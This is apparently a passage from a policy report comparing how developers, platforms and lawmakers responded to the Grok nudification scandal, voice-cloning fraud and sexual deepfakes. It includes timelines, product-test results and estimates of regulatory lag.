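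The EU added its ban to the AI Act through a package of amendments mainly intended to simplify the law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The ban applied from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of AI system covered by the ban. The first is intended to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The second has some other purpose, but such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The second kind could include a general image generator, and it closely fits Grok in January 2026. The ban does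 not apply to what happened then, but a provider with the same gaps now would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that national market surveillance authorities will be the main enforcers, and gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

Ofcom's rule on hash matching deals instead with copies of intimate images. Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that certain platforms should use the technique. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, confirmed this measure ahead of the others in the same consultation and noted that generative AI was making intimate image abuse more common. Platforms had until 30 September to adopt hash matching or show that they had something equally effective. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) opened a programme to monitor compliance, working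 with SWGfL, the charity behind StopNCII. SWGfL's research suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience this abuse each year. The rule would have done little against the newly made pictures of January, but it could stop an abuser from reposting a picture that the victim had already reported.

| Measure | Took effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on Grok | 10 and 11 January | Both lifted by 1 February |
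| UK offence of creating or requesting an intimate image | 6 February | In force |
| UK offence of making or supplying a nudification tool | 29 June | In force |
| Ofcom's hash-matching measure | 30 September | In force; no compliance results published |
| EU ban on nudification systems | 2 December | In force for only a few days |
| Ofcom and European Commission cases against X | Opened 12 and 26 January | Both undecided |

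Together these measures cover several parties that Ofcom could not reach in January, including the person who makes the request and the maker of the tool. Standalone chatbots are still only partly covered by the Online Safety Act. Wiggin notes that the Crime and Policing Act also gives ministers a power to make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, which could close that gap.

### What each view can take from the case

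Grok is the clearest example for people who want safeguards before release. The harm was familiar, RAINN had named both the company and the misuse, and competitors were already refusing many of the requests that Grok accepted. It is hard to see what xAI learned from the public's use of Grok in those weeks that it could not have learned from its own tests of the editing button or from the history of DeepNude.

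Supporters of waiting can reply that xAI's control of the model made a difference. Once X restricted the Grok account, the flood of public images largely ended, which no developer could have achieved with an open-weight model. They can add that Parliament had the creation offence ready and that the scandal gave ministers the reason to use it. But the case weakens their assumption that the maker has a motive to correct the product. xAI acted on 9 and 14 January, after regulators and governments had intervened, and the delay harmed the people in the pictures. Its first response also kept the feature for paying customers.

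The law supports the case for preparation more than the technology does. The UK offence took effect about six weeks after the requests began, because Parliament had already passed it. The EU had no equivalent ban in its AI Act, and its new one took 11 months. However, the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess risks, and neither prevented the abuse. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation* reports that more than 30 MPs and peers had written to Ofcom in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, asking it to investigate urgently whether X was meeting its legal duties.

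Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it has. The Grok case partly supports both answers, since existing rules covered X but not everything xAI offered. The EU's new ban and the UK's reasonable-steps defence now give companies a legal reason to add safeguards before release, which a warning from campaigners had not done.

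## Voice cloning from 2016 to 2026: how companies and regulators responded

The laws that followed the Grok scandal cover intimate images but not fake phone calls. The main harm from voice cloning, fraud, was already a crime, so much depended on what the companies building the tools chose to do. Adobe, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Microsoft made quite different choices about similar technology.

### From 20 minutes of speech to 15 seconds

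Before 2016, a company that wanted a synthetic copy of a voice usually had to record the speaker in a studio for many hours. Adobe's VoCo, which drew early warnings about fraud, needed about 20 minutes of recorded speech. PC Perspective (2016) expected people to use it mostly to fix mistakes in audiobooks and podcasts, whose makers already have long recordings of the speaker. Later that month, a contributor to Adobe's user forum (*Adobe VoCo*, 2016) relayed the company's statement that VoCo was "still a research prototype" with no planned release. Adobe never released it and does not appear to have explained why, so it is unclear whether the warnings influenced the decision.

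Other companies soon offered the same ability. In April 2017, Lyrebird announced that it could clone a voice from one minute of speech. The company later became part of Descript, whose software lets users edit a recording by editing its transcript, much as VoCo did.

| Year | System | Speech needed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | VoCo | About 20 minutes | Nobody outside Adobe |
| 2017 | Lyrebird | One minute | The public, according to the company's plans |
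| 2023 | ElevenLabs | Just over one minute | Anyone who signed up |
| 2024 | OpenAI's Voice Engine | 15 seconds | A few trusted partners |
| 2026 | Speechify | 5 to 60 seconds | Paying subscribers |

These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how convincing each copy was. The drop from 20 minutes to 15 seconds still matters because 20 minutes of a private person's speech is hard to collect without their knowledge, while 15 seconds may be available in a social media clip. Voice Engine needs so little audio because it has already learned from many recordings and transcripts how different people pronounce a given text, so OpenAI does not retrain it for each speaker.

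### ElevenLabs opens its tool to everyone

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former employees of Google and Palantir, opened a public test on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. The following weekend, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted clips in which the apparent voices of celebrities made racist and violent statements. Cox, a reporter at Motherboard, found a link to the ElevenLabs test beside some of the clips. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) describes how reporters copied President Biden's voice within seconds and made it announce an invasion of Russia.

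On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said it could trace any clip to the account that made it. The company invited opinions on three remedies, quoted by International Business Times: asking for payment details or identification, asking for a sample of the speaker reading a set text, or withdrawing the tool and checking every request by hand. By 1 February it had decided to stop free users from cloning voices, release a detector and ban accounts that people reported for harmful content.

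ElevenLabs responded quickly, and its response suited the abuse that had just occurred. Requiring payment may deter someone who copies celebrities for amusement, but it will not deter a criminal who expects to take thousands of dollars from a family. The company required technical verification for a more demanding product called Professional Voice Cloning, but it did not adopt the prompted recording for its ordinary cloning tool. Two years later, Consumer Reports could still clone a voice with ElevenLabs by ticking a box.

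ElevenLabs has since added safeguards. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a list of blocked voices, a check that compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user, filters for fraudulent text, and a watermark. It does not specify whether the live check applies to every cloning product.

### OpenAI separates speaking from copying

OpenAI developed its voice cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its test. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) reports that the company used the model to let ChatGPT speak in September 2023. In November it offered developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording by a professional actor. Customers could make the model read any text, but only in one of these voices.

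A few OpenAI partners began testing custom voices privately in late 2023. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, which announced its voice-cloning model and the decision not to release it widely. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not build tools that let individual users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored its use. It thought any wide release should include a "no-go voice list" of prominent people and a check that the speaker had knowingly taken part.

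OpenAI also asked others to prepare, for example by urging banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Giving institutions time to prepare is the argument for an adaptation buffer. OpenAI's restraint probably denied criminals one good tool, but it could not give banks a head start because ElevenLabs had already been selling voice cloning to the public for more than a year.

OpenAI has loosened the restriction slowly. Salama (2025) announced wider access to custom voices in *Updates for developers building with voice* on 22 December 2025, but only for eligible customers who contact the company. By autumn 2026 OpenAI required each customer to upload two recordings, one of the speaker reading a consent sentence and one for the model to copy, and rejected the request if the speakers did not match. An organisation could create at most 20 voices this way. Any developer could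 also create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a medium pitch. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person or a child's voice. Most customers who want a distinctive voice for a product can therefore get one without copying anybody.

### Microsoft withholds one model and publishes another

Microsoft first made a choice similar to OpenAI's. Claburn reports in The Register that it kept its VALL-E 2 model from the public because people might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. But on 25 August 2025, Microsoft researchers published VibeVoice, an open-weight model that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four voices.

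On 5 September Microsoft removed the speech-generating code from its public page. The log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) attributes the removal to use "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but does not describe the misuse. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and in 2026 the page still linked to the model's files. In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) argue that punishing users is insufficient because people keep the copies they have downloaded. They want developers to be liable for negligence unless they take reasonable steps before release to prevent deepfakes.

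Microsoft released *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* on 3 December 2025 without the component that would let users turn a recording into a new voice. Users instead choose among voices that Microsoft supplies. The model adds a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, along with an inaudible watermark. People downloaded it more than 268,000 times in one month, so a speech model can be popular without a cloning feature.

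Microsoft published VibeVoice Realtime even though, by its own test results, the model imitated voices slightly better than VALL-E 2, which it withheld. On a standard measure of how closely generated speech matches a sample speaker, VibeVoice Realtime scored 0.695 and VALL-E 2 scored 0.643. Before publishing VibeVoice Realtime, Microsoft removed the part that lets a user choose whom to imitate. This probably makes copying a voice harder but doesn't prevent it, because anyone can train the downloaded files further.

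### How the safeguards fail

A spoken consent check compares the speaker's reading of a sentence with the voice sample, so it needs a limit for how similar the two recordings must be. A loose limit lets through other people who sound alike, while a strict one rejects the real owner when their voice sounds different or their microphone is poor. OpenAI uses one fixed sentence in each of 16 languages. ElevenLabs generates a new script for each check, which is harder to prepare for. Either check could accept a good clone made with another service, because a clone can read any script, so the protection depends partly on the safeguards of the least careful seller.

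The check can also exclude people who need the technology most. Doctors testing Voice Engine restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. She could no longer read a consent sentence in that voice.

A company with a blocked list compares each voice sample with the voices of well-known people and refuses any match. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that its list covered hundreds of public figures, Biometric Update reported. Such a list could have stopped many of the 4chan clips. It would not stop a criminal from copying a grandson's voice to deceive his grandmother, because no company can list everyone.

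An audio watermark is a pattern that software can detect but people can't hear. ElevenLabs recently adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. SynthID helps platforms label uploaded clips and investigators trace recordings. Someone answering the phone has no software to detect the pattern, and the limited sound quality of a phone line may damage it. Microsoft's spoken notice would warn anyone who heard it, but a user can cut it out of a recording before playing it to a victim.

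Detectors look for signs of synthesis after a recording has been made. ElevenLabs released a free detector in June 2023, but the company says it identifies only audio from its own tools. A negative result therefore does not rule out audio made with another company's product. Detectors that try to cover every source often struggle to separate real voices from synthetic ones, according to NBC Miami.

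Paid accounts add a small cost and a payment record. ElevenLabs charged $5 when Consumer Reports tested it. The payment record helps investigators if the customer used their own name and card, but a fraudster may have used somebody else's.

### Tests of the products on sale

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, published a study of six voice cloning services in March 2025. According to IT Brew (2025), Consumer Reports staff tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, as an impostor would. The table combines IT Brew's account with NBC Miami's.

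| Service | Proof of consent required | Result | Price of a custom voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | No obstacle | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| Resemble AI | A recording made at the time | Testers defeated it easily | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Harder to defeat, but not secure | Free |

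Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a name and email address to open an account. Claburn reports that PlayHT and Speechify had also promoted their tools for prank calls, a form of impersonation. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, argued that some of these companies might already be breaking consumer protection law. She acknowledged that open source software complicates the matter, but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better.

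Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample, relied partly on what companies reported about themselves, and received no answer from some of them. These limits matter little for the main finding, because one successful clone is enough to show that ticking a box does not prevent cloning.

On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer campaign group, and law students at UCLA asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a new test of the service. Speechify now charged $19 a month for the plan that included cloning and prompted users to read a script, both changes since 2025. The testers found that neither the script nor the box established that the speaker had agreed. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and the service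 read aloud several typical scam messages, including a plea from a grandchild under arrest. They also recreated a fake call from President Biden that had caused a national scandal in 2024.

The complaint was written by advocates who wanted the company investigated, and it covers only one service. But it includes a test of the safeguard that many reformers recommend. A prompted script protects people only if the software checks both the words and the voice, so the number of companies that have added one is a poor measure of progress.

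### Frauds and impersonations

The 2019 fraud against a British energy company began with a phone call to its head, who thought he was speaking to his superior at the German parent company. The accent and manner sounded familiar, and he sent the money to what he took to be a Hungarian supplier. When the caller asked for another payment, the head noticed that the call came from an Austrian number and refused. Farid describes a much larger case from early 2020, in which a caller imitating a company director persuaded a bank in the United Arab Emirates to transfer $35 million.

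Family-emergency scams use the same method against individuals instead of companies. In early 2023 a mother received a call from what sounded like her daughter, in distress, and a man demanded $50,000 for the girl's release. She soon learned that her daughter was safe. The scam is much older than voice cloning, and frightened relatives have long mistaken a crying stranger for a grandchild. Unless somebody records the call, nobody can later establish whether the voice was a clone or an actor.

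Cloned voices can also damage a reputation. Police in Baltimore arrested a school's former athletic director in 2024 for allegedly creating a recording in which the principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording resembles a deepfake image more than a scam call because it circulated and analysts could examine it.

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that since April criminals had been impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often sent to other current or former officials. They aimed to win the target's trust and then gain access to personal accounts. In July the State Department disclosed that someone had impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two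 of them. People with professional security staff therefore receive these messages too, although the department did not report that anyone had given the impostor information.

### Why the loss figures are weak

The figures that campaigners cite most often count all impostor scams, whether or not the criminal used AI. The FTC received more than 850,000 reports of these scams for 2023. About a fifth involved a loss, and the losses totaled $2.7 billion. Claburn presumes that cloning accounted for a small portion. Losses for 2025 were $3.5 billion, which the Consumer Federation of America (2026) describes as nearly three times the 2020 amount.

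Something other than cheap voice cloning must explain much of that growth. If losses nearly tripled, the 2020 total was about $1.2 billion. Losses therefore rose by about $1.5 billion by the end of 2023, the first year in which ElevenLabs offered cloning to the public, and by about $0.8 billion over the next two years.

The federation's documents also give two very different figures for older Americans' losses, $445 million for 2024 and $7.7 billion for 2025. The second covers every kind of crime that older people reported to the FBI's internet crime centre, so it doesn't show how much they lost to impersonation, let alone to cloned voices. Reported totals also leave out victims who never complain. The number of people who lose money to cloned voices could therefore be much higher or lower than campaigners suppose. NBC Miami found little research on how often criminals use AI in phone scams,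 so it's hard to know whether any company's safeguard has reduced these scams.

### The Biden robocall and an old law

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a voice like President Biden's discouraged them from voting. After voters had heard the message, Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the audio to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' own detector gave an 84% match once Pindrop had cleaned up the recording. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs suspended the user responsible.

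On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC did not need a new statute because the act already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Automated callers may still use AI voices with the recipient's consent, although press accounts, such as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*, often describe the ruling as a ban on AI voices in robocalls.

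The later penalties were based on different rules, which cover caller ID. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million over its failure to check the caller's number properly. In September the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had admitted organising the scheme, $6 million for displaying a false number. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The law on false caller ID applied to Kramer regardless of how the voice was produced, which supports the view that general laws can deal with new tools. Lingo's settlement may matter more in future, because carriers handle many calls and have licences to protect.

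The FCC's ruling adds little protection against ordinary fraud, because a criminal willing to commit fraud won't ask the victim's permission to use an artificial voice.

### Rights over a voice, and duties for toolmakers

Tennessee, home to much of the American music industry, was the first state to cover AI voice imitation in its law on the use of a person's identity. Its governor signed the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. The Act protects a recognisable voice, real or simulated, against unauthorised commercial use. It also allows suits against anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

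The words "primary purpose" limit how the Act applies to general cloning services, whose makers can point to legitimate uses such as audiobooks, translation and speech for people with disabilities. The Consumer Federation of America nonetheless alleges that Speechify violates the Act and newer digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. A court could decide that offering some legitimate uses is not enough, but no ruling on that complaint has settled the question.

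The federal equivalent is the NO FAKES Act, which four senators published as a draft in October 2023. The draft would have let people control digital copies of their voice and appearance, and made people liable for making or distributing unauthorised copies and platforms liable for hosting them. Members of Congress introduced the bill in July 2024 and again in April 2025. It was still a bill in 2026, when Inserra criticised its breadth.

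The FTC has also moved slowly. In 2024 it finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, then proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. By March 2025 the extension had made no apparent progress, and Consumer Reports (2025) was petitioning the agency to finish it and to act against companies that knowingly help fraudsters. Without the extension, the rule covers a caller who pretends to be from a tax office but not one who pretends to be someone's daughter. Fraud law covers both, but extending the rule would make it easier to recover victims' money.

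### Defending a live call

The main defences against abusive images depend on a stored file, but a live call involves no upload to scan. A phone company trying to detect cloned voices would have to analyse private conversations as they happened and decide within seconds whether to interrupt. The money may be gone before a relative or an accountant reports the call.

People cannot reliably recognise cloned voices by ear either. Farid cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about four times in five and recognised artificial voices as artificial in only 60% of cases. The more dependable defences do not rely on how the voice sounds. A relative can hang up and call back on a known number, or ask for a code word the family agreed beforehand, a precaution covered in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A company can require a second person to approve any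 unusual payment. These measures work equally well against a human mimic, and they keep working as the clones improve.

Call centres are better placed than households to detect cloned voices, because a business can screen its own incoming calls. Pindrop sells software for this, and ElevenLabs helps another detection company, Reality Defender, improve its real-time tools. Phone companies can also verify that a call comes from the number it displays. This would not expose a cloned voice, but it makes it harder for a stranger to call under a relative's number.

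Voice messages like those from the Rubio impersonator are an intermediate case because they leave a recording. But Signal's encryption prevents the company from reading or hearing messages, so only a recipient who becomes suspicious can have the recording tested.

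## How long the lags were and what shortened them

The lag in the legal response to voice cloning was one of the shortest or one of the longest, depending on the starting point. The FCC ruled on AI voices in automated calls 18 days after the fake Biden call, but about 59 months after the first widely reported fraud with a cloned voice. The figures for sexual deepfakes also differ widely. Reddit closed its main deepfake forum 58 days after the first news report, but 101 months passed before federal law required platforms to remove such images on request. The choice of figure depends on whether one wants to know when somebody first acted or when victims could rely on help.

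### Six tools and their dates

The table covers six tools that gave the public a new ability. The figures in brackets are the lag from capability, then the lag from harm, in months unless another unit is given. A minus sign means the law was already in force.

| Tool | Open to the public | First documented misuse | Developer's fix | Platform rule | Law in force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
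| Early voice cloning | April 2017 | March 2019 | None known | None known | 8 Feb 2024 (82 / 59) | Aug 2024 (88 / 65) |
| Face swapping | Dec 2017 | 11 Dec 2017 | None | 7 Feb 2018 (2 / 2) | 1 July 2019 (19 / 19) | 7 April 2026 (100 / 100) |
| DeepNude | 23 June 2019 | 26 June 2019 | 27 June 2019 (4 days / 1 day) | July 2019 (about 1 / 1) | 1 July 2019 (8 days / 5 days) | Aug 2024 (62 / 62) |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 22 Aug 2022 | 20 Sept 2022 | Nov 2022 (3 / 2) | May 2025 (33 / 32) | 1 July 2019 (−38 / −39) | 7 April 2026 (44 / 43) |
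| ElevenLabs | 23 Jan 2023 | 28 Jan 2023 | 1 Feb 2023 (9 days / 4 days) | None known | 8 Feb 2024 (13 / 12) | Aug 2024 (19 / 19) |
| Grok's picture editing | Late Dec 2025 | 2 Jan 2026 | 14 Jan 2026 (3 weeks / 12 days) | The same restrictions | 6 Feb 2026 (6 weeks / 5 weeks) | Users by July 2026; xAI not yet |

For the voice tools, the legal date is that of the FCC's ruling, although fraud was already a crime. For the first three image tools, it is the date of Virginia's law on sharing fakes. Most US states already had such laws when Grok's editing button appeared, so its row uses the new British offence of creating such images. The enforcement dates come from Lingo Telecom's settlement, San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites and the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. Prosecutors may have brought earlier cases that drew less notice, for instance under South Korea's 2020 law.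 The technology blog Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them.

In five of the six cases somebody documented abuse within a month of release, so the two lags are almost equal, and the evidence that supporters of waiting want before anyone acts arrived early. The four makers that responded did so within about two months of that evidence. The timing of the laws varied much more. Virginia's legislators had approved their law before DeepNude and Stable Diffusion appeared, and Parliament had approved the creation offence before Grok's editing button appeared, so those lags are short or negative. In the other three cases the wait for a law was between one and five years.

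DALL·E 2 has no row because there is no lag to calculate. OpenAI put its filters in place before release, and nobody has documented large-scale abuse of it.

### Old laws and existing powers

Every legal response that took effect within about two months of a scandal rested on a statute that legislators had already passed. The FCC's robocall ruling interpreted a 1991 act. South Korea widened its 2020 offence about two months after students and journalists exposed the Telegram groups. British ministers brought into force an offence that Parliament had approved the previous summer. Like the robocall ruling, the NO FAKES Act deals with copied voices, but it would create a new federal right, and it was still a bill more than two years after its first draft.

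An existing law against sharing intimate images makes a quick response to deepfakes possible but does not guarantee one. New York criminalised the sharing of real intimate images in 2019, six years after its lawmakers first considered it. The legal scholar Franks, who worked on the first attempt in 2013, noted that 42 states had already done so. New York did not make sexual deepfakes a crime until 2023, whereas Virginia extended its law to cover them within 19 months of the first reports.

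Once US state legislators began extending intimate image abuse laws to cover deepfakes, they moved faster than they had in passing the original laws. A lawyer who specialises in sex crimes told The 19th (2024), a US news site, that only three states had laws on intimate image abuse ten years earlier. ITIF counted 48 states with such laws in January 2024, which implies an increase of four or five states a year. Only about a dozen of those laws then covered synthetic images, but two years later Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes, an increase of about 17 a year. These rates are rough because the counts come from different organisations.

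Applying an old law to a new harm also limits the response to what the law's wording can cover. The FCC's ruling covers automated calls but not a criminal who dials someone by hand and speaks through a voice changer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the older example of the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose drafters tried to make it neutral between technologies. Home video recorders and later streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen.

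A regulator that already has powers can start quickly. Ofcom wrote to X three days after Reuters counted requests for Grok to undress people, and it opened a formal case a week later. No US regulator had a duty to police image generators in September 2022, and Eshoo's letter to the White House about Stable Diffusion led to no restriction. But Ofcom had still not decided its case 11 months after opening it. The regulators that finished quickly did not have to prove that a company had broken the law. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within nine days of the Reuters count, and the FCC only had to interpret its statute.

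### Liability, intermediaries and famous victims

The best evidence for any single cause of shorter lags comes from an experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues that varied only how the images were reported. X removed the nudes reported under copyright law and left the others up. Companies seem to act faster when they expect that a court could hold them liable. Copyright reports were far less effective across many web hosts, where that expectation is weaker.

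A new liability takes time to have this effect, because legislators usually give companies a period to prepare. Of the 101 months before the federal removal duty took effect, the last 12 came after the president signed the Take It Down Act. The FTC sent its first warning letters to nudify companies the day after the duty began. Six months later, it did not appear to have sued anyone under the Act.

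Pressure from an intermediary works fast once the intermediary decides to act, but that decision can take years. MrDeepFakes stayed online for about seven years despite Reddit's ban, bad publicity and several state laws, then closed when one provider withdrew its service. Comparing the site before and after the withdrawal avoids many of the differences that complicate other comparisons, but it doesn't show what made the provider act. Civitai banned models of real people 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation.

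Famous victims got quick attention from platforms and politicians, but not necessarily a law. After fakes of a famous singer spread in January 2024, X blocked searches for the singer's name within three days and senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act within six. X lifted its block two days later, and the bill had still not become law nearly three years later. In South Korea that year, the victims included many students unknown to the public, and legislators changed the law in about two months. The existing Korean offence probably explains the difference better than who the victims were.

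Fame may have mattered more in the voice cases. Families had been reporting cloned voices in fake emergencies for a year before the FCC's ruling, but a call imitating the president prompted the commission to act. That call also came two days before a primary election, so nobody can tell how much of the urgency was due to the president's fame rather than the election.

### Ready-made tools and control of the model

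Hash matching was available long before regulators required it for intimate images of adults. StopNCII opened in December 2021, almost 58 months before Ofcom's rule took effect. Ofcom (2023), in a timetable last updated in July 2026, says it brought its decision on hash matching forward to 18 May because women and girls urgently needed better protection. Most of the other measures in the same June 2025 consultation had to wait until autumn. Ofcom also brought forward a rule on how platforms should respond during a crisis, which is a matter of staff and procedures, and announced that decision only a month later. Having an existing tool may have helped Ofcom decide on hash matching sooner, but it doesn't explain the early decision on crisis response, whereas urgency explains both.

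Whether a maker still controlled its tool after release seems to have had little effect on how soon it acted. ElevenLabs, which hosts its voice tool, announced restrictions nine days after opening it. Microsoft removed the speech code from its open-weight model VibeVoice 11 days after publication, and the developer of DeepNude, whose program ran on buyers' own computers, withdrew it after four days. Control did make a large difference to what the action achieved, because only ElevenLabs' change reached everyone who already had the tool.

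Control over a product also did not guarantee a fast response. xAI could have changed Grok for everyone on the first day, but its main restrictions took about three weeks. ElevenLabs was a small company embarrassed by its product, whereas xAI had advertised Grok's permissiveness. A maker's willingness to lose the feature probably explains more of the difference in speed than its technical control does.

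### What the quick responses left undone

The table lists six of the responses that changed a tool, a platform's rules or the law within about two months of the abuse surfacing, and what people could still do after each one.

| Response | Time since the abuse surfaced | What remained possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withdraws DeepNude | 1 day | People kept and shared copies | Displacement |
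| ElevenLabs stops free voice cloning | 4 days | Paying users could copy a voice by ticking a box | Partial fix |
| X restricts the Grok account for everyone | 12 days | People could use Grok's app and website | Partial fix |
| FCC rules on AI voices | 18 days | Fraudsters could ignore the rule or call in person | Partial fix |
| Reddit bans sexual deepfakes | 58 days | Many members moved to MrDeepFakes | Displacement |
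| South Korea widens its offence | About 2 months | Private chats remained hard to police | Partial fix |

No one who controlled the two displaced activities wanted to stop them, since users had their own copies of DeepNude and the forum's members could move to another site. The partial fixes mostly covered the abuse that had made the news. Even so, X's restrictions largely ended the stream of public images from Grok's account, which helped the people being targeted at the time.

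Announcements can make a lag look much shorter than it was. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. Counting that warning as a safeguard would put the lag from harm at roughly zero, although the tool worked as before. The first technical limit came on 9 January and exempted paying users. In late January, Grok still complied with most of Reuters' test requests.

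ElevenLabs' lag also depends on the end point. Its first restriction came four days after the harm, but the company still had no effective check that the speaker had agreed when Consumer Reports published its test in March 2025, more than two years after the harm.

### Published measurements of regulatory delay

Few researchers have tried to measure how long regulation takes to catch up with a technology, and those who have use different start and end points. Packin and Bagby (2020), in *Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, measure from the first detectable activity that someone could regulate to an effective response. None of the six responses in the last table would clearly qualify as effective. Packin and Bagby also list obstacles to regulation, including doubt about which agency should act, rivalry between agencies, missing legal authority and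 reluctance in Congress. The FCC faced almost none of these when it responded to the robocall. Missing authority did hold up Ofcom, which could not investigate the making of images in the standalone Grok app.

Liu divides the delay into an observational lag before anyone can reliably see the problem, an institutional lag before authorities respond, and a distributive lag before help reaches the people affected. For sexual deepfakes, a journalist found the Reddit forum within weeks, so the observational lag was short and nearly all of the delay was institutional. Cloned-voice fraud is still in its observational lag because nobody knows how many reported impostor scams involve AI. Liu does not measure the lags, so these categories only help sort cases.

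*Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2013, comes closest to providing a set of estimates. The notes distinguish regulatory lag, when rules trail a technology already in use, from regulatory delay, when a technology has to wait for permission. Tampering with telephone networks spread from the mid-1960s, and the main US computer crime laws came in the 1980s, a lag of about two decades. High-speed automated trading became possible around 1998. After share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, took 35 days to publish new rules for pausing trading.

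In trading, as with the robocall, the response to the crisis took weeks and the response to the technology took years. The quick rule was also partial, because at first it covered only shares in two large indexes and some related products. According to the notes, response times are roughly the length of a political cycle. The federal removal duty took 101 months, about as long as two presidential terms.

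Older technologies generally went unregulated for longer. According to a historical comparison reproduced in Media Confidential's *There's time for everything including AI* (2023), Congress gave the government power over railway prices more than half a century after the first public steam railway. A reader of the LessWrong notes added aviation, which the United States regulated in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. The exceptions resemble the quick responses to deepfakes. Common Dreams (2023) recounts that a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and Congress strengthened the existing drug regulator the next year. Congress regulated nuclear power a year after the first atomic bombs, but the government had built that technology itself.

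*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has more recent data, drawn from 684 federal documents on AI. Several of the enacted ones took more than a year to pass, with a maximum of 664 days. This measures only the time from proposal to enactment. For sexual deepfakes, even 664 days would be about a fifth of the time between the first news report and the federal removal duty, so most of the wait must have fallen outside the formal passage of a bill. The figure also leaves out bills that have not passed, such as the DEFIANCE Act, which had been pending for more than 1,000 days by December 2026.

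*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved had filed for US investors before and after each one. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously disclosed that kind of risk, and it did so by the next regular filing in only 99 of them, or about 9%. These statements cover risks to investors, though, and a company may fix a product without mentioning the problem to shareholders.

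Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data*, argues that innovation is speeding up while agencies slow down, and proposes investment data as a remedy. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* suggests tracking how quickly regulators investigate, how often they enforce and how late their guidance arrives. More fundamentally, it argues that no one has established what causes a government to pass an AI law, even though the number of these laws has surged.

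### Limits of the comparison

The six cases became known because they became scandals, and scandals attract responses. Abuse that stays in private chats or on a small foreign website has no first news report and often no response, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table suggests.

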